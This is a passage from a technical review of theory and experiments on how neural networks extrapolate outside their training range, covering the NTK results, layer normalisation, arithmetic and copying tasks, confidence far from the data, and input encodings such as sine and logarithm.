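In their own trials, Aguilar and colleagues used such a strip to choose among four ways of representing the input and always found the right one, while cross-validation did so 81 per cent of the time. The method works only if the right representation is among the candidates. Training on the strip only extends the training range.

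### Rules smooth enough to continue

Some assumptions about the true rule make its continuation unique. One is that the rule is holomorphic on a region of the complex plane, meaning that a convergent power series gives its values around every point there. If two functions are holomorphic on a connected region and agree on an interval within it, however short, they agree throughout the region. This assumption excludes the function that switches to 6|x| − 9, because its second derivative jumps from 2 to 0 at x = 3.

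Requiring a function to be holomorphic does not rule out x² + 0.045x¹⁰, which is as smooth as x² and differs from it by at most 0.045 between −1 and 1. In general, continuing a function from approximate data is unstable, meaning that a small error inside the interval can become enormous outside it. For example, a polynomial of degree 10 can stay within 0.001 of zero from −1 to 1 and still reach 262 at x = 2.

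Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, restore stability by also limiting how large the function can be. For training inputs between −1 and 1, a function of one variable must be holomorphic and stay below a fixed size throughout an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. The larger the ellipse, the less a function that is tiny on the interval can grow just outside it.

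For example, suppose the learner has to extrapolate to the interval from −2 to 2. If the ellipse reaches from −52 to 52, the condition in *Into the Danger Zone* guarantees an error that falls roughly as 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples. The function x² never exceeds 2,704 in size on this ellipse, so a limit of 2,704 allows it. The same limit excludes x² + 0.045x¹⁰, which reaches more than 6,000 trillion there. The theorem therefore avoids the problem of two rules that look alike on the training range because its assumptions exclude one of them.

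The guarantee holds for any test distribution inside the wider range. The usual theorems about distribution shift are weaker here because they bound the error on the new distribution by the error on the old one plus a penalty for the distance between the two, and the penalty remains however much data the learner has.

Adcock and colleagues' result also covers functions of many inputs, even infinitely many. If later inputs matter less and less to the answer, each input's test range can be wider than the last, without limit. Noise in the training answers reduces the guaranteed accuracy. If every training answer may be off by one part in a million, the error in the example above is guaranteed to be at most about one part in 10,000, times a constant that depends on the function and the range.

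However, the theorem is too limited for arithmetic. The test range of each input is finite, and the choice of network depends on that range, much as in the universal approximation theorem. The theorem also uses very unusual networks, which are tanh networks that imitate polynomials and have hidden weights restricted to a discrete set of values. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do no better than the polynomials. Finally, the theorem concerns the weights with the lowest training loss and does not show that gradient descent would find them.

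A stronger assumption does give exact answers for numbers of every size. If a learner knows that the rule is a quadratic, three noiseless examples determine it everywhere. Aguilar and colleagues state more generally that if the class of models contains the true rule on all inputs, and the data fit no other model in that class, then the extrapolation error is zero under every test distribution. The lemma is easy to prove, but finding the right class of models is hard.

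### A bound for Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over every setting of a network's weights, updates it on the data, and predicts by averaging the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their updated probabilities. *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, derives an error bound for such a learner without assuming anything about how the inputs arise. The title refers to singular learning theory (SLT), which assumes that all examples come from one distribution, and algorithmic information theory (AIT), which does not.

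The post considers yes-or-no questions and a learner whose starting probability is spread evenly over a bounded region of weights. For any setting of the weights, the learner's total error on a sequence of examples, measured in bits, is at most that setting's total error, plus a small tolerance for each example, plus a one-off term. This term is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of the region whose settings give nearly the same predictions as the chosen one on every possible input.

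If one setting in a million computes the right rule everywhere, the learner's total loss is at most about 20 bits. The learner loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right answer a probability of ½ or less, so it can make at most about 20 such mistakes, however long the sequence is and wherever the inputs come from.

But all 20 mistakes could come as soon as the inputs leave the training range. The learner makes few of them inside the range if the remaining rules agree there. It must also be told the right answer after every prediction, in the new range as well as the old. The bound therefore guarantees that the learner will adapt quickly to larger numbers, but not that it will get them right the first time.

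When numbers are given as magnitudes and can be arbitrarily large, the bound can be vacuous. Suppose a single unit compares x with y by computing a weighted sum. Changing the weight on x from 1 to 1.001 changes the sum by 0.001x, which grows without limit as x grows. No region of weights, however small, gives nearly the same predictions on all inputs, so the one-off term in the bound is infinite. Goodfire notes that restricting the inputs to those the learner might actually receive makes this term finite but gives up the unbounded domain.

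The post takes its method from Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal in which the learner assigns starting probabilities to computer programs instead of network weights. There the bound on total error is roughly the length of the shortest program for the rule, and the rules of arithmetic have short programs. If the starting probabilities over a network's weights resembled those over programs, a Bayesian network would learn arithmetic with few errors too. The post expresses doubt that this holds for arbitrary architectures. It might hold for some that can imitate a general computer, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps, but the post gives no proof. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian updating, so the bound does not directly cover networks trained in practice.

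### Training in the neural tangent kernel regime

Gradient descent on a real network is usually too complicated to analyse exactly, but it becomes manageable in an idealised case called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its weights start at random values of a suitable scale, and it trains in infinitely small steps. With so many weights, each needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the data, so the effect of a small change to any weight stays practically the same throughout training.

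If the output at x = 3 is too low, a training step raises it, and the same weight changes also move the output at x = 6. The kernel K(6, 3) measures how strongly a correction at 3 carries over to 6. In general, K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight at x multiplied by its sensitivity to the same weight at x′.

Since K does not change during training, there is a formula for the final network. Leaving aside the random output that it starts with, which averages zero, the network computes

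f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the coefficients a₁ to aₙ make f fit all the training answers. The output at x = 6 is still a side effect of fitting the examples, but one can now calculate it. The formula also describes the inductive bias exactly. Among all the functions that the kernel can express and that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest norm, which measures the overall size of the coefficients needed to express a function.

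### Straight lines along every ray

Xu and colleagues used this formula to prove how a ReLU network with one hidden layer behaves beyond its training data. Their first theorem concerns the points tv, which lie on a ray from the origin in any direction v. As t grows, the slope of the output along the ray approaches a constant, and the difference between the slope and this constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

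Far from the origin, each hidden unit stays on or stays off. At the point tv, a unit with weights w and constant b computes t(w·v) + b before applying the ReLU. Once t is larger than |b|/|w·v|, the first term dominates and the sign no longer changes. Units with w·v close to zero take the longest to settle. If v has length 1 and the weights and constants are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution at the start of training, the share of units not yet in their final state at distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is about 3 per cent at t = 10 and 0.3 per cent at t = 100. Once every unit has settled, the output is a straight-line function of t.

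Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, its output along any direction eventually becomes a straight line. The theorem also gives a rate at which the output approaches that line, though the constants depend on the training data and the direction. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the straight line began almost at the edge of the training range.

Such a network can therefore extrapolate a rule only if the rule is nearly straight along rays from the origin, as x + y is and xy is not. Even for x + y, the theorem does not guarantee that the network's line has the right slope.

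### Addition from four examples

Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in the NTK regime, matches a linear rule with d inputs on every possible input if its training set includes d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. For addition, the network can add any two numbers after training on four examples: (1, 0) with answer 1, (0, 1) with answer 1, (−1, 0) with answer −1, and (0, −1) with answer −1.

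Their proof uses a network without additive constants, and it works because the nonlinear parts of the kernel cancel. Opposite inputs have opposite answers, so by symmetry their coefficients in the formula for f are also opposite. Each pair therefore contributes a multiple of K(x, x₁) − K(x, −x₁). This difference is linear in x, just as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for a single unit. So f is linear, and addition is the only linear function that fits the four examples.

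The second theorem of Xu and colleagues relaxes this requirement, which real training sets do not meet. If the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a square centred there, then the network's output converges to the linear rule at every input as the number of examples grows.

The theorem depends on the directions of the examples, not on their size. In a network without additive constants, multiplying all the inputs by 1,000 multiplies the output by 1,000, so a network that adds 3 and 4 correctly also adds 3,000 and 4,000 correctly. But it may be wrong on inputs that lie in a direction not covered by the examples.

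The simplest case is a network with one input, trained on the rule f(x) = x using only positive numbers. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(wx), so it is on only when w and x have the same sign. No training example switches on the units with negative w, so training leaves them unchanged. The kernel K(x, x′) is 0 whenever x and x′ have opposite signs, so the formula gives 0 for every negative input. The network outputs 5 at x = 5 but 0 at x = −5. In a network with additive constants, some units are on for inputs of both signs, so the output at −5 need not be 0, but the training examples do not require it to be −5 either.

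For addition, pairs of positive numbers cover only a quarter of the directions, so the theorem gives no guarantee for sums that involve negative numbers. Xu and colleagues also found much larger errors in experiments when they removed some directions from the training data.

Linear regression would recover both weights of x + y from (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone, because it cannot represent a kink at the origin. A ReLU network needs examples on both sides of the origin to rule out a kink there.

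### One layer normalisation keeps the output bounded

A network that extrapolates in a straight line can also produce dangerously extreme outputs, for instance when it sets the voltages of a robot arm. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that adding a single layer normalisation prevents this. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, takes the numbers produced by a layer, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 1, 2 and 6 into about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and it turns 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 into exactly the same numbers.

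Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth without layer normalisation, in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, some finite training set always makes the output grow without limit, even after averaging over random starting weights. The kernel grows with the size of the input. If the training inputs all lie at acute angles to one another and their answers are not all zero, the growing terms in the formula for the trained network's output cannot cancel in every direction.

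With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, K(x, x) stays below some constant C for every x. The normalisation divides one quantity by another that grows at the same rate, so the kernel levels off as x moves away from the origin. Every kernel satisfies K(x, x′)² ≤ K(x, x) · K(x′, x′), so each term K(x, xᵢ) in the formula lies between −C and C. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ depend only on the training data, and they are finite as long as the kernel does not make some training examples redundant. The output is the sum of the n terms multiplied by their coefficients, so it is bounded for every finite training set.

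The output of a particular finite network is bounded for a simpler reason. After normalisation, the squares of a layer's N outputs add up to N. If no connection bypasses this layer, the later layers receive inputs only from a bounded region, so the final output is bounded whatever the weights are. But the size of this bound depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound holds for all the weight settings that minimise the training loss. To get a bound that depends only on the architecture and the data, they need an argument about which of those settings training reaches.

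They then trained finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on data from a sine curve, a straight line or a quadratic. Outside the training range, the outputs of networks without normalisation continued the local trend in a straight line. The outputs of networks with at least one layer normalisation soon levelled off, and the position of the normalisation made little difference.

Levelling off helped on the practical problem of predicting a measure of structural difference for proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. Networks without normalisation explained 31 per cent of the variance, and those with it explained 50 per cent. On proteins of familiar sizes, the figures were 58 and about 60 per cent. The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions on large proteins, which is the kind of error that a bounded output prevents.

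For addition and multiplication, a bounded output is wrong for all sufficiently large numbers, as it is with tanh units. On the straight-line data, only the plain ReLU network continued the rule, and normalisation stopped it from doing so. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that normalisation solves extrapolation, and they note that continuing a linear trend is right for some datasets.

### How far the idealisation carries over to real networks

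Unlike networks in the NTK regime, real networks have layers of finite width and train in steps of noticeable size for a limited time. A more basic difference is that their hidden units can change a great deal during training and come to respond to features useful for the task. In the NTK regime, the hidden units keep almost exactly the random features they started with.

Even so, the broad predictions hold up well in experiments. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained networks outside the training range, and the lines accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. This held for networks of different depths and widths and with different training settings. The networks of Ziomek and colleagues also behaved as the theory predicted, although they had only 128 units and the theory assumes infinitely many.

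These successes are weaker evidence for the NTK idealisation than they may seem, because some of the behaviour follows from the architecture. However it was trained, a finite ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line, and a network with full layer normalisation must stay bounded. The NTK also predicts how soon the output becomes straight and what slope it will have. In the experiments the output becomes straight early, which supports the first prediction. The evidence for exact slopes is less complete, because Xu and colleagues measured small errors on linear rules when the data covered all directions, but a learned weight of 1.001 instead of 1 could also produce small errors.

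When a network has very many inputs, the straight-line growth may not appear at moderate distances. Ziomek and colleagues point out that the kernel of such a ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become large. They connect this with a 2023 finding by Kang and colleagues that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to revert to the best constant prediction. This exception matters little for arithmetic on two magnitudes, which has only two inputs.

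The NTK idealisation is least informative about whether training can produce an exact rule, as the optimists need it to. A network might learn such a rule by reorganising its hidden units around the structure of the task. The NTK regime excludes this reorganisation by assumption, so its theorems cannot show that it never happens. For multiplying magnitudes with ReLU units, training cannot produce an exact rule because no weights implement one.

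## Experiments with ordinary networks outside their training range

The simplest way to test the theory on real networks is to train one on a known function over a short interval and then compare its outputs with the function's values outside that interval.

### Squaring with three activation functions

In their squaring experiment, Rocha and colleagues used three networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units and a different activation function. The outputs of all three departed from the parabola as soon as x left the interval from −3 to 3.

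Beyond its last kink, the ReLU network continued roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6. The slope can be a little lower than 6 because the last piece has the average slope of the curve over its width. If that piece runs from 2.5 to 3, its slope is about 5.5.

In the sigmoid network, the units that are still changing at x = 3 level off one after another, so the output climbs for a while and then flattens. In the trained network, it flattened near 20 at one end and near 23 at the other. Both values are well above 9, the height of the parabola at x = 3, because some units were still far from levelling off at that point. The ends differ because units with a positive weight on x reach their upper level on the right, and those with a negative weight reach it on the left.

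The sigmoid network's output is bounded, but its error is not, contrary to Rocha and colleagues' description. At x = 100, where the true value is 10,000, the sigmoid network is off by nearly 10,000 and the line 6x − 9 is off by 9,409.

The GELU network's output grew in both directions, as GELU(x) + GELU(−x) does. Of the 64 hidden units, 34 had positive weights on x and 30 had negative weights, so a different group of units grew at each end. The output's slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network gave about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

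Rocha and colleagues repeated the GELU experiment with 4 to 128 units, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew on both sides. In the remaining network, every weight on x was positive, so the output levelled off at a constant on the left. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the other two, so a test limited to that range would have made GELU look like a partial solution.

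### What more data changes inside the range

More examples improve the fit inside the range, mainly because the network learns better places to change slope. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points of the same parabola. They counted the kinks in each trained network's output, ignoring slope changes smaller than 0.05. The counts were 10, 10, 11 and 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

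Each hidden unit adds at most one kink, so the network could have no more than 12, however many examples there were. The nearly eightfold improvement came mostly from placing the kinks better. More units would allow more kinks, but training does not place them perfectly. In another set of runs, the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times that of the best possible function with the same number of pieces.

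Far beyond x = 3, the network still continues its last linear piece, and a better fit only brings the slope of that piece closer to 6.

### Rules made of straight pieces

A ReLU network extrapolates much better when the rule consists of straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues report that a network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner at 0 extrapolates with essentially no error.

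They give two conditions for this kind of success, representability and observability. Representability means that the network can compute the rule exactly. Observability means that the data determine which of the functions the network can compute is the right one. For a ReLU network, they take observability to mean that every corner of the rule lies inside the training range. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, for example, but if the training range contains only three of them, nothing in the data indicates the other 47.

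These conditions are not quite sufficient. A ReLU network that matches |x| between −3 and 3 could still bend at x = 10, so the data do not fully determine the function, and success depends on training not adding such a bend. The rule f(x) = x has no corners, so any training range meets the second condition, but the theory of Xu and colleagues shows that a network without additive constants outputs 0 for every negative number if it trains only on positive ones. The training data must therefore cover the relevant directions as well as the corners.

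### Which rules succeed

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments on ReLU networks with 2 or 4 layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. The networks had 1, 2 or 8 inputs and trained on 20,000 examples. In most tests, each input stayed between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1 during training, and the test range extended to ±2, ±5 or ±10.

The straight-line fits used 5,000 random directions for each network, with 100 predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training range. According to the paper's main text, R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in every case, but the appendix gives this result for only over 96 per cent of cases.

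An R² of 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to x² for x from 1 to 11 has an R² of about 0.96. The result rules out networks that continue the parabola, but not networks that curve slightly.

The networks failed on three kinds of rule: quadratics, sums of cosines, and sums of square roots. The failure on square roots, which grow slowly, shows that fast growth is not the cause. The tangent to √x at x = 1 reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16. A network that continues in a straight line therefore gives answers that are too large.

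Networks extrapolated linear rules successfully across a wide range of training settings. They also extrapolated the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, but only with suitable settings. A ReLU network can compute both kinds of rule exactly, so the difference must come from training.

Ordinary networks do not always extrapolate linear rules well. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks trained to return a single input number unchanged. They had three hidden layers of 8 units and differed only in their activation function. The average error rose steeply on both sides of the training range, and faster with more strongly non-linear activations. Many of the networks could have represented f(x) = x exactly, but they typically did not learn it.

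Part of the conflict with Xu and colleagues may come from how the two papers measure error. Xu and colleagues report percentages, so a network with a slope of 1.01 instead of 1 is off by 1 per cent at every input size, even as its absolute error grows. The networks in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* were also much smaller, and activations that level off cannot continue a straight line.

### Copying numbers after training only on even ones

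In some of their tests on linear rules, Xu and colleagues held one input at 0.1 throughout training. The errors became much larger, because a network cannot learn how an input affects the answer if that input never varies.

Marcus's experiment with even numbers raises the same problem. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes an earlier version, in which a network with five input units and five output units, one for each binary digit, has to copy even numbers such as 00010 and 01100. When Marcus informally asked adults what the output should be for 11111, they consistently answered 11111.

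Marcus (2003) acknowledges that the training examples do not prove which rule is right. A rule that copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones fits them just as well as one that copies every number. He points out that hardly anyone would choose such a rule, but that some networks learn it.

The reason is visible in the weights. In a network without hidden layers, output j is

yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + wⱼ₃x₃ + wⱼ₄x₄ + wⱼ₅x₅ + bⱼ.

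Since x₅ is 0 in every training example, each weight wⱼ₅ keeps its random starting value, like the weights on an unused digit place. The correct value of the last output is always 0 in training, so the network learns to ignore the other four digits when computing it. When the input is odd, the last output is little more than an untrained random weight. Each of the other four outputs also has an untrained random weight added to it.

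Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment from 100 random sets of starting weights. They counted an answer as correct if every output fell on the right side of 0.5. The network copied all 16 even numbers but only 12 per cent of the odd ones. Training never changes the weights on the last digit, so the successes on odd numbers came from lucky starting values.

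### Sharing weights between digits

Mitchell and Bowers then replaced the separate weights with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position:

yⱼ = … + v₋₁xⱼ₋₁ + v₀xⱼ + v₁xⱼ₊₁ + …

Copying requires v₀ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network can learn these values from the first four digits alone, and the same values apply to the last digit. This network copied every odd number correctly.

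The filter works because moving a digit to another position moves the correct output by the same amount. Mitchell and Bowers call this a symmetry of the task. They also argue that people depend on the same structure, and would find it much harder to handle an unfamiliar symbol if each digit had its own arbitrary symbols and the output were in scrambled order.

*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) compared convolution with three other fixes. All four reduced the mean squared error on odd numbers from 0.99 to less than 0.0001.

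One workaround was to represent the digit 0 by the number 1 and the digit 1 by the number 0. The last input is then always 1 during training, so its weights change. Mitchell and colleagues call this a cheap hack because it fails if more than one digit stays constant.

Another fix was to require the weight matrix to be orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths and right angles. Once the first four digits are mapped to the first four outputs, the last digit can only map to the last output. Its sign may be wrong, but taking the absolute value at the output corrects this. This fix also requires all but one of the digits to vary.

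The third was to convert the digits into a single magnitude and fit a straight line. This works for numbers of any size, but it removes the difficulty by changing the encoding. Mitchell and colleagues add that a multilayer network with sigmoid units in place of the straight line would soon become inaccurate outside its training range.

Convolution is the most interesting way to help networks generalise in arithmetic, because the same filter also works on longer numbers. A convolutional network can learn to multiply a binary number by 2, since doubling shifts every digit one place to the left. But copying and shifting are easy cases, in which each output digit depends on a single input digit. When two numbers are added, a carry can travel the whole length of the number, so an output digit can depend on many input digits.

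Weight sharing refutes the general claim that neural networks cannot handle a digit value in a position where it never appeared during training. It does not refute Marcus's narrower point, which concerned networks that learn each weight separately. Someone still has to choose an architecture in which all digit positions follow the same rule, though convolution came from work on images and predates this task by almost two decades.

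Networks can fail to learn such relations even without a constant digit. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests in which networks had to decide whether two strings of binary digits were equal. The training and test pairs came from one random split, so this was not extrapolation. Ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, but on new pairs they stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Five hidden layers raised accuracy on new pairs to 61 per cent for strings of three digits. Training on 95 per cent of the available pairs of ten-digit strings raised it to at most 68 per cent. Adding units that compute |x − y| for each pair of digits raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

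### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Networks with many inputs often behave quite differently outside their training range. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They tested trained networks on blurred or noisy images, drawings instead of photographs, and other changed inputs. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training set.

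The more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess, the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the average of the training answers for squared error, and the frequency of each category in the training data for a classifier.

Kang and colleagues traced this drift to the later layers. Training adjusts the weights to respond to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network, and the additive constants increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated that the constants alone would produce an output close to the best constant guess.

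This seems to contradict the results on x², where the networks' outputs grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues respond that the settings differ, since their claim covers only networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and a classifier's probabilities cannot diverge in any case. These differences matter, but they do not fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues also observed it in networks that predict unbounded quantities, and the same shrinking signal appeared with and without normalisation.

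The kind of change to the input probably matters more. Blurring a photograph weakens the patterns a network responds to and keeps the pixel values within fixed limits, whereas doubling a number given as a magnitude strengthens the signal the network uses. In a ReLU network without additive constants, doubling every input doubles the output, so the signal cannot shrink. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1, which excludes arbitrarily large numbers.

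One of their exceptions fits this explanation. When they added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages moved away from the constant guess, and its internal signal grew. They suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier photographs.

Drifting towards a constant would not improve answers in arithmetic. The average of x² between −3 and 3 is 3, a worse estimate of 6² (36) than 27.

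### Whether the network signals that it is out of range

The drift towards a constant can warn users that an answer may be wrong. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right category, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction of the rewards favours declining. As the images became less familiar, these networks declined more often. Standard classifiers, whose training data includes no such option, almost never declined.

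*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU classifiers whose inputs can grow without limit are almost always highly confident far from their training data. A classifier computes a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Far from the origin in any fixed direction, a ReLU network's scores are straight-line functions of the distance t. If there are two categories, with scores 2t and t, the probability of the leading one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10, although the network has no more evidence at the larger distance.

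As a remedy, Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the training lowers confidence on each sampled input and on the nearby input on which the network is most confident. They propose the method for bounded domains such as images. Whole numbers have no upper limit, so this training cannot cover them all.

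A common measure of uncertainty in a predicted quantity is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Rocha and colleagues tested this measure on sin(x² + y²), whose waves form rings around the origin. They trained six networks on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4.

Let u = x² + y². The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test queries cover u from 4.84 to 16. The sine repeats every 2π (about 6.28), so the answer at u = 8 is the same as at u = 1.72, which is in the training range. The training data and the period together determine the answers to 56.3 per cent of the test queries.

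The ensemble had an error of 4.43 on these queries and 4.21 on the rest, although the true answers always lie between −1 and 1. Its members disagreed by only about a quarter of their error. The distance to the nearest training example was also misleading, because it averaged 1.16 for the queries that the data settled and 0.82 for the others. A detector based on distance would therefore treat the settled queries as more doubtful.

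The disagreement between the networks in the ensemble clearly understated their error. ReLU networks that fit the same data tend to continue in similar straight lines outside the training range, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. In a further test on an inverse-square rule, the disagreement was only 9 per cent of the error.

The figure of 56.3 per cent is harder to interpret. The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, so the period cannot be determined from them without further assumptions. Rocha and colleagues obtained the period from a search over formulas that allowed the sine as an operation, and the search recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly. But that formula gives a value for every query, including the remaining 43.7 per cent. The division between settled and unsettled queries comes from keeping the formula's period and discarding the rest of the formula. A distance detector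 that has no information about the period makes no error in flagging all the distant queries as doubtful.

### Whether generalisation requires an exact rule

Rocha and colleagues conclude from these and other cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They call the two equivalent when the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so that both give the same output for every admissible input. They acknowledge that this criterion is not a theorem.

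The same kind of network succeeds on |x| and fails on x², which is good evidence that representation matters. Too little data or poor training alone would not explain the difference.

Approximation errors can also grow in calculations with many stages. A chain of exact stages stays exact, but an approximate stage passes its error on to the next. If each stage doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the error after twenty stages is about 105.

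However, taken literally, the criterion is too strong, because a model can be useful outside its training range without computing the exact rule. Suppose a ReLU network learns √(1 + x²) between −10 and 10 and continues along the tangent at each end. It has not learned the rule, but its error outside the training range never exceeds 0.5 per cent. Adcock and colleagues' theorem also guarantees small errors over a limited distance for sufficiently smooth functions. Rocha and colleagues concede that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a rule that also levels off.

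If they replied that none of these is exact generalisation, the criterion would amount to little more than the claim that a model is right everywhere only if it computes the right function. Their conditions for refuting it have the same weakness. One requires a fitted network to agree exactly with a rule that is not piecewise linear, even on test inputs chosen to expose its errors, so a network accurate only to within a tolerance could never meet it, however useful that network was.

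The criterion is more persuasive for arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. Rounding to the nearest whole number corrects an error only if it is below ½. With rounding, a network that computes 1.001x + y gives the correct sum of two whole numbers x and y for every positive x up to 499, and a wrong sum for every x from 501 onwards.

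## Experiments that build the target's structure into inputs, activations or wiring

A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| because two of its units compute |x| exactly. For a rule that ReLU units cannot compute, a designer can build the missing structure into the inputs, the activation function, or the wiring, meaning how the parts of the network connect and combine their results.

### Encoding the inputs

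In the sine experiment of Aguilar and colleagues, an ordinary feed-forward network had an error of 155.9 per cent outside its training range of −π to π, whereas always answering 0 would have given an error of 100 per cent. They then trained an identical network on the same curve but gave it the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x. Both networks had an error of 0.3 per cent inside the training range, and the second network's error was also 0.3 per cent outside it.

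The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius 1, with x as the angle. As x goes from −π to π, the point travels once around the circle, so training on that range covers the points produced by any x outside it. Extrapolating in x therefore only requires interpolating on the circle. For example, x = 7 gives (0.657, 0.754), and so does x = 7 − 2π, or about 0.717, which is inside the training range.

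This is an easy test because the network only has to copy the first number in the pair, which is already the answer. The encoding also forces the network's output to have a period of 2π, so the network would fail to extrapolate if the data came from the polynomial that approximates the sine on the training range.

Folding distant inputs back works only for periodic rules. For x², Aguilar and colleagues used logarithms, since log(x²) = 2 log x is a straight line in log x. They trained on noisy values of x² for x from 1 to 2 and tested on x from 2 to 10. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2 per cent. A feed-forward network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3 per cent, hardly better than the 85.1 per cent for a network given plain x.

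Taking logarithms compresses the inputs but does not bring the test values into the training range. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, so the network still has to extrapolate. The linear fit can only continue along its line, whereas the network can curve away from it. Always answering 4, the value of x² at the upper end of the training range, would give an error of about 90 per cent, so the network barely continued the trend.

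The same thing happened with real data. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known exoplanets orbiting within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. With a logarithmic encoding, a linear fit had an error of 3.8 per cent and a feed-forward network 60.9 per cent, so the encoding and the model have to suit each other.

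A partly correct encoding can be better or worse than none. In a test with several periodic inputs, an encoding with a frequency 10 per cent too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact encoding and 0.554 for none. Inside the range, the wrong frequency did slightly better than the right one, so the mistake could not be detected from the error there. Encoding only some of four interacting inputs was worse than encoding none.

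Even with the exact encoding, a network needs enough training examples to cover the folded space. Aguilar and colleagues found that the number required grew roughly as 4ⁿ for n inputs, which is about 65,000 examples for eight inputs.

### Matching the activation function

Xu and colleagues gave networks a squaring activation, trained them on quadratic rules with inputs between −1 and 1, and tested them on inputs between −5 and 5. Networks with two layers, one hidden and one output, extrapolated well, but networks with four layers did not.

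With one hidden layer of squaring units, the output is always a quadratic, so enough data will identify the right one. With three hidden layers, the output can be a polynomial of degree 8, and training has to cancel every power above x². A leftover term of 0.00001x⁸ changes the output by at most 0.00001 inside the training range, but by 3.9 at x = 5. So the right activation is not enough if the network can combine its units into a more complicated function than the rule.

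For periodic rules, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proposed an activation called Snake:

Snake(z) = z + sin²(az)/a,

where a sets the frequency of the wave. Researchers had tried a plain sine before, but networks that use it are hard to train because gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions. Ziyin and colleagues blamed the way the sine rises and falls. Snake never falls, since its slope, 1 + sin(2az), is always between 0 and 2.

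They proved that networks with one hidden layer of Snake units can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function over all numbers. The reason is that two units with opposite weights cancel each other's straight part:

Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = (1 − cos(2az))/a.

Such pairs produce cosine waves of any frequency, and the additive constants shift the waves sideways. Sums of shifted waves can approximate periodic functions, as in a Fourier series.

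The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In Ziyin and colleagues' test on sin x, with the parameter a fixed at 10, the trained network continued the wave with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height, while ReLU and tanh networks failed. They also reported success on real data, including weekly temperatures on an island south of Tokyo.

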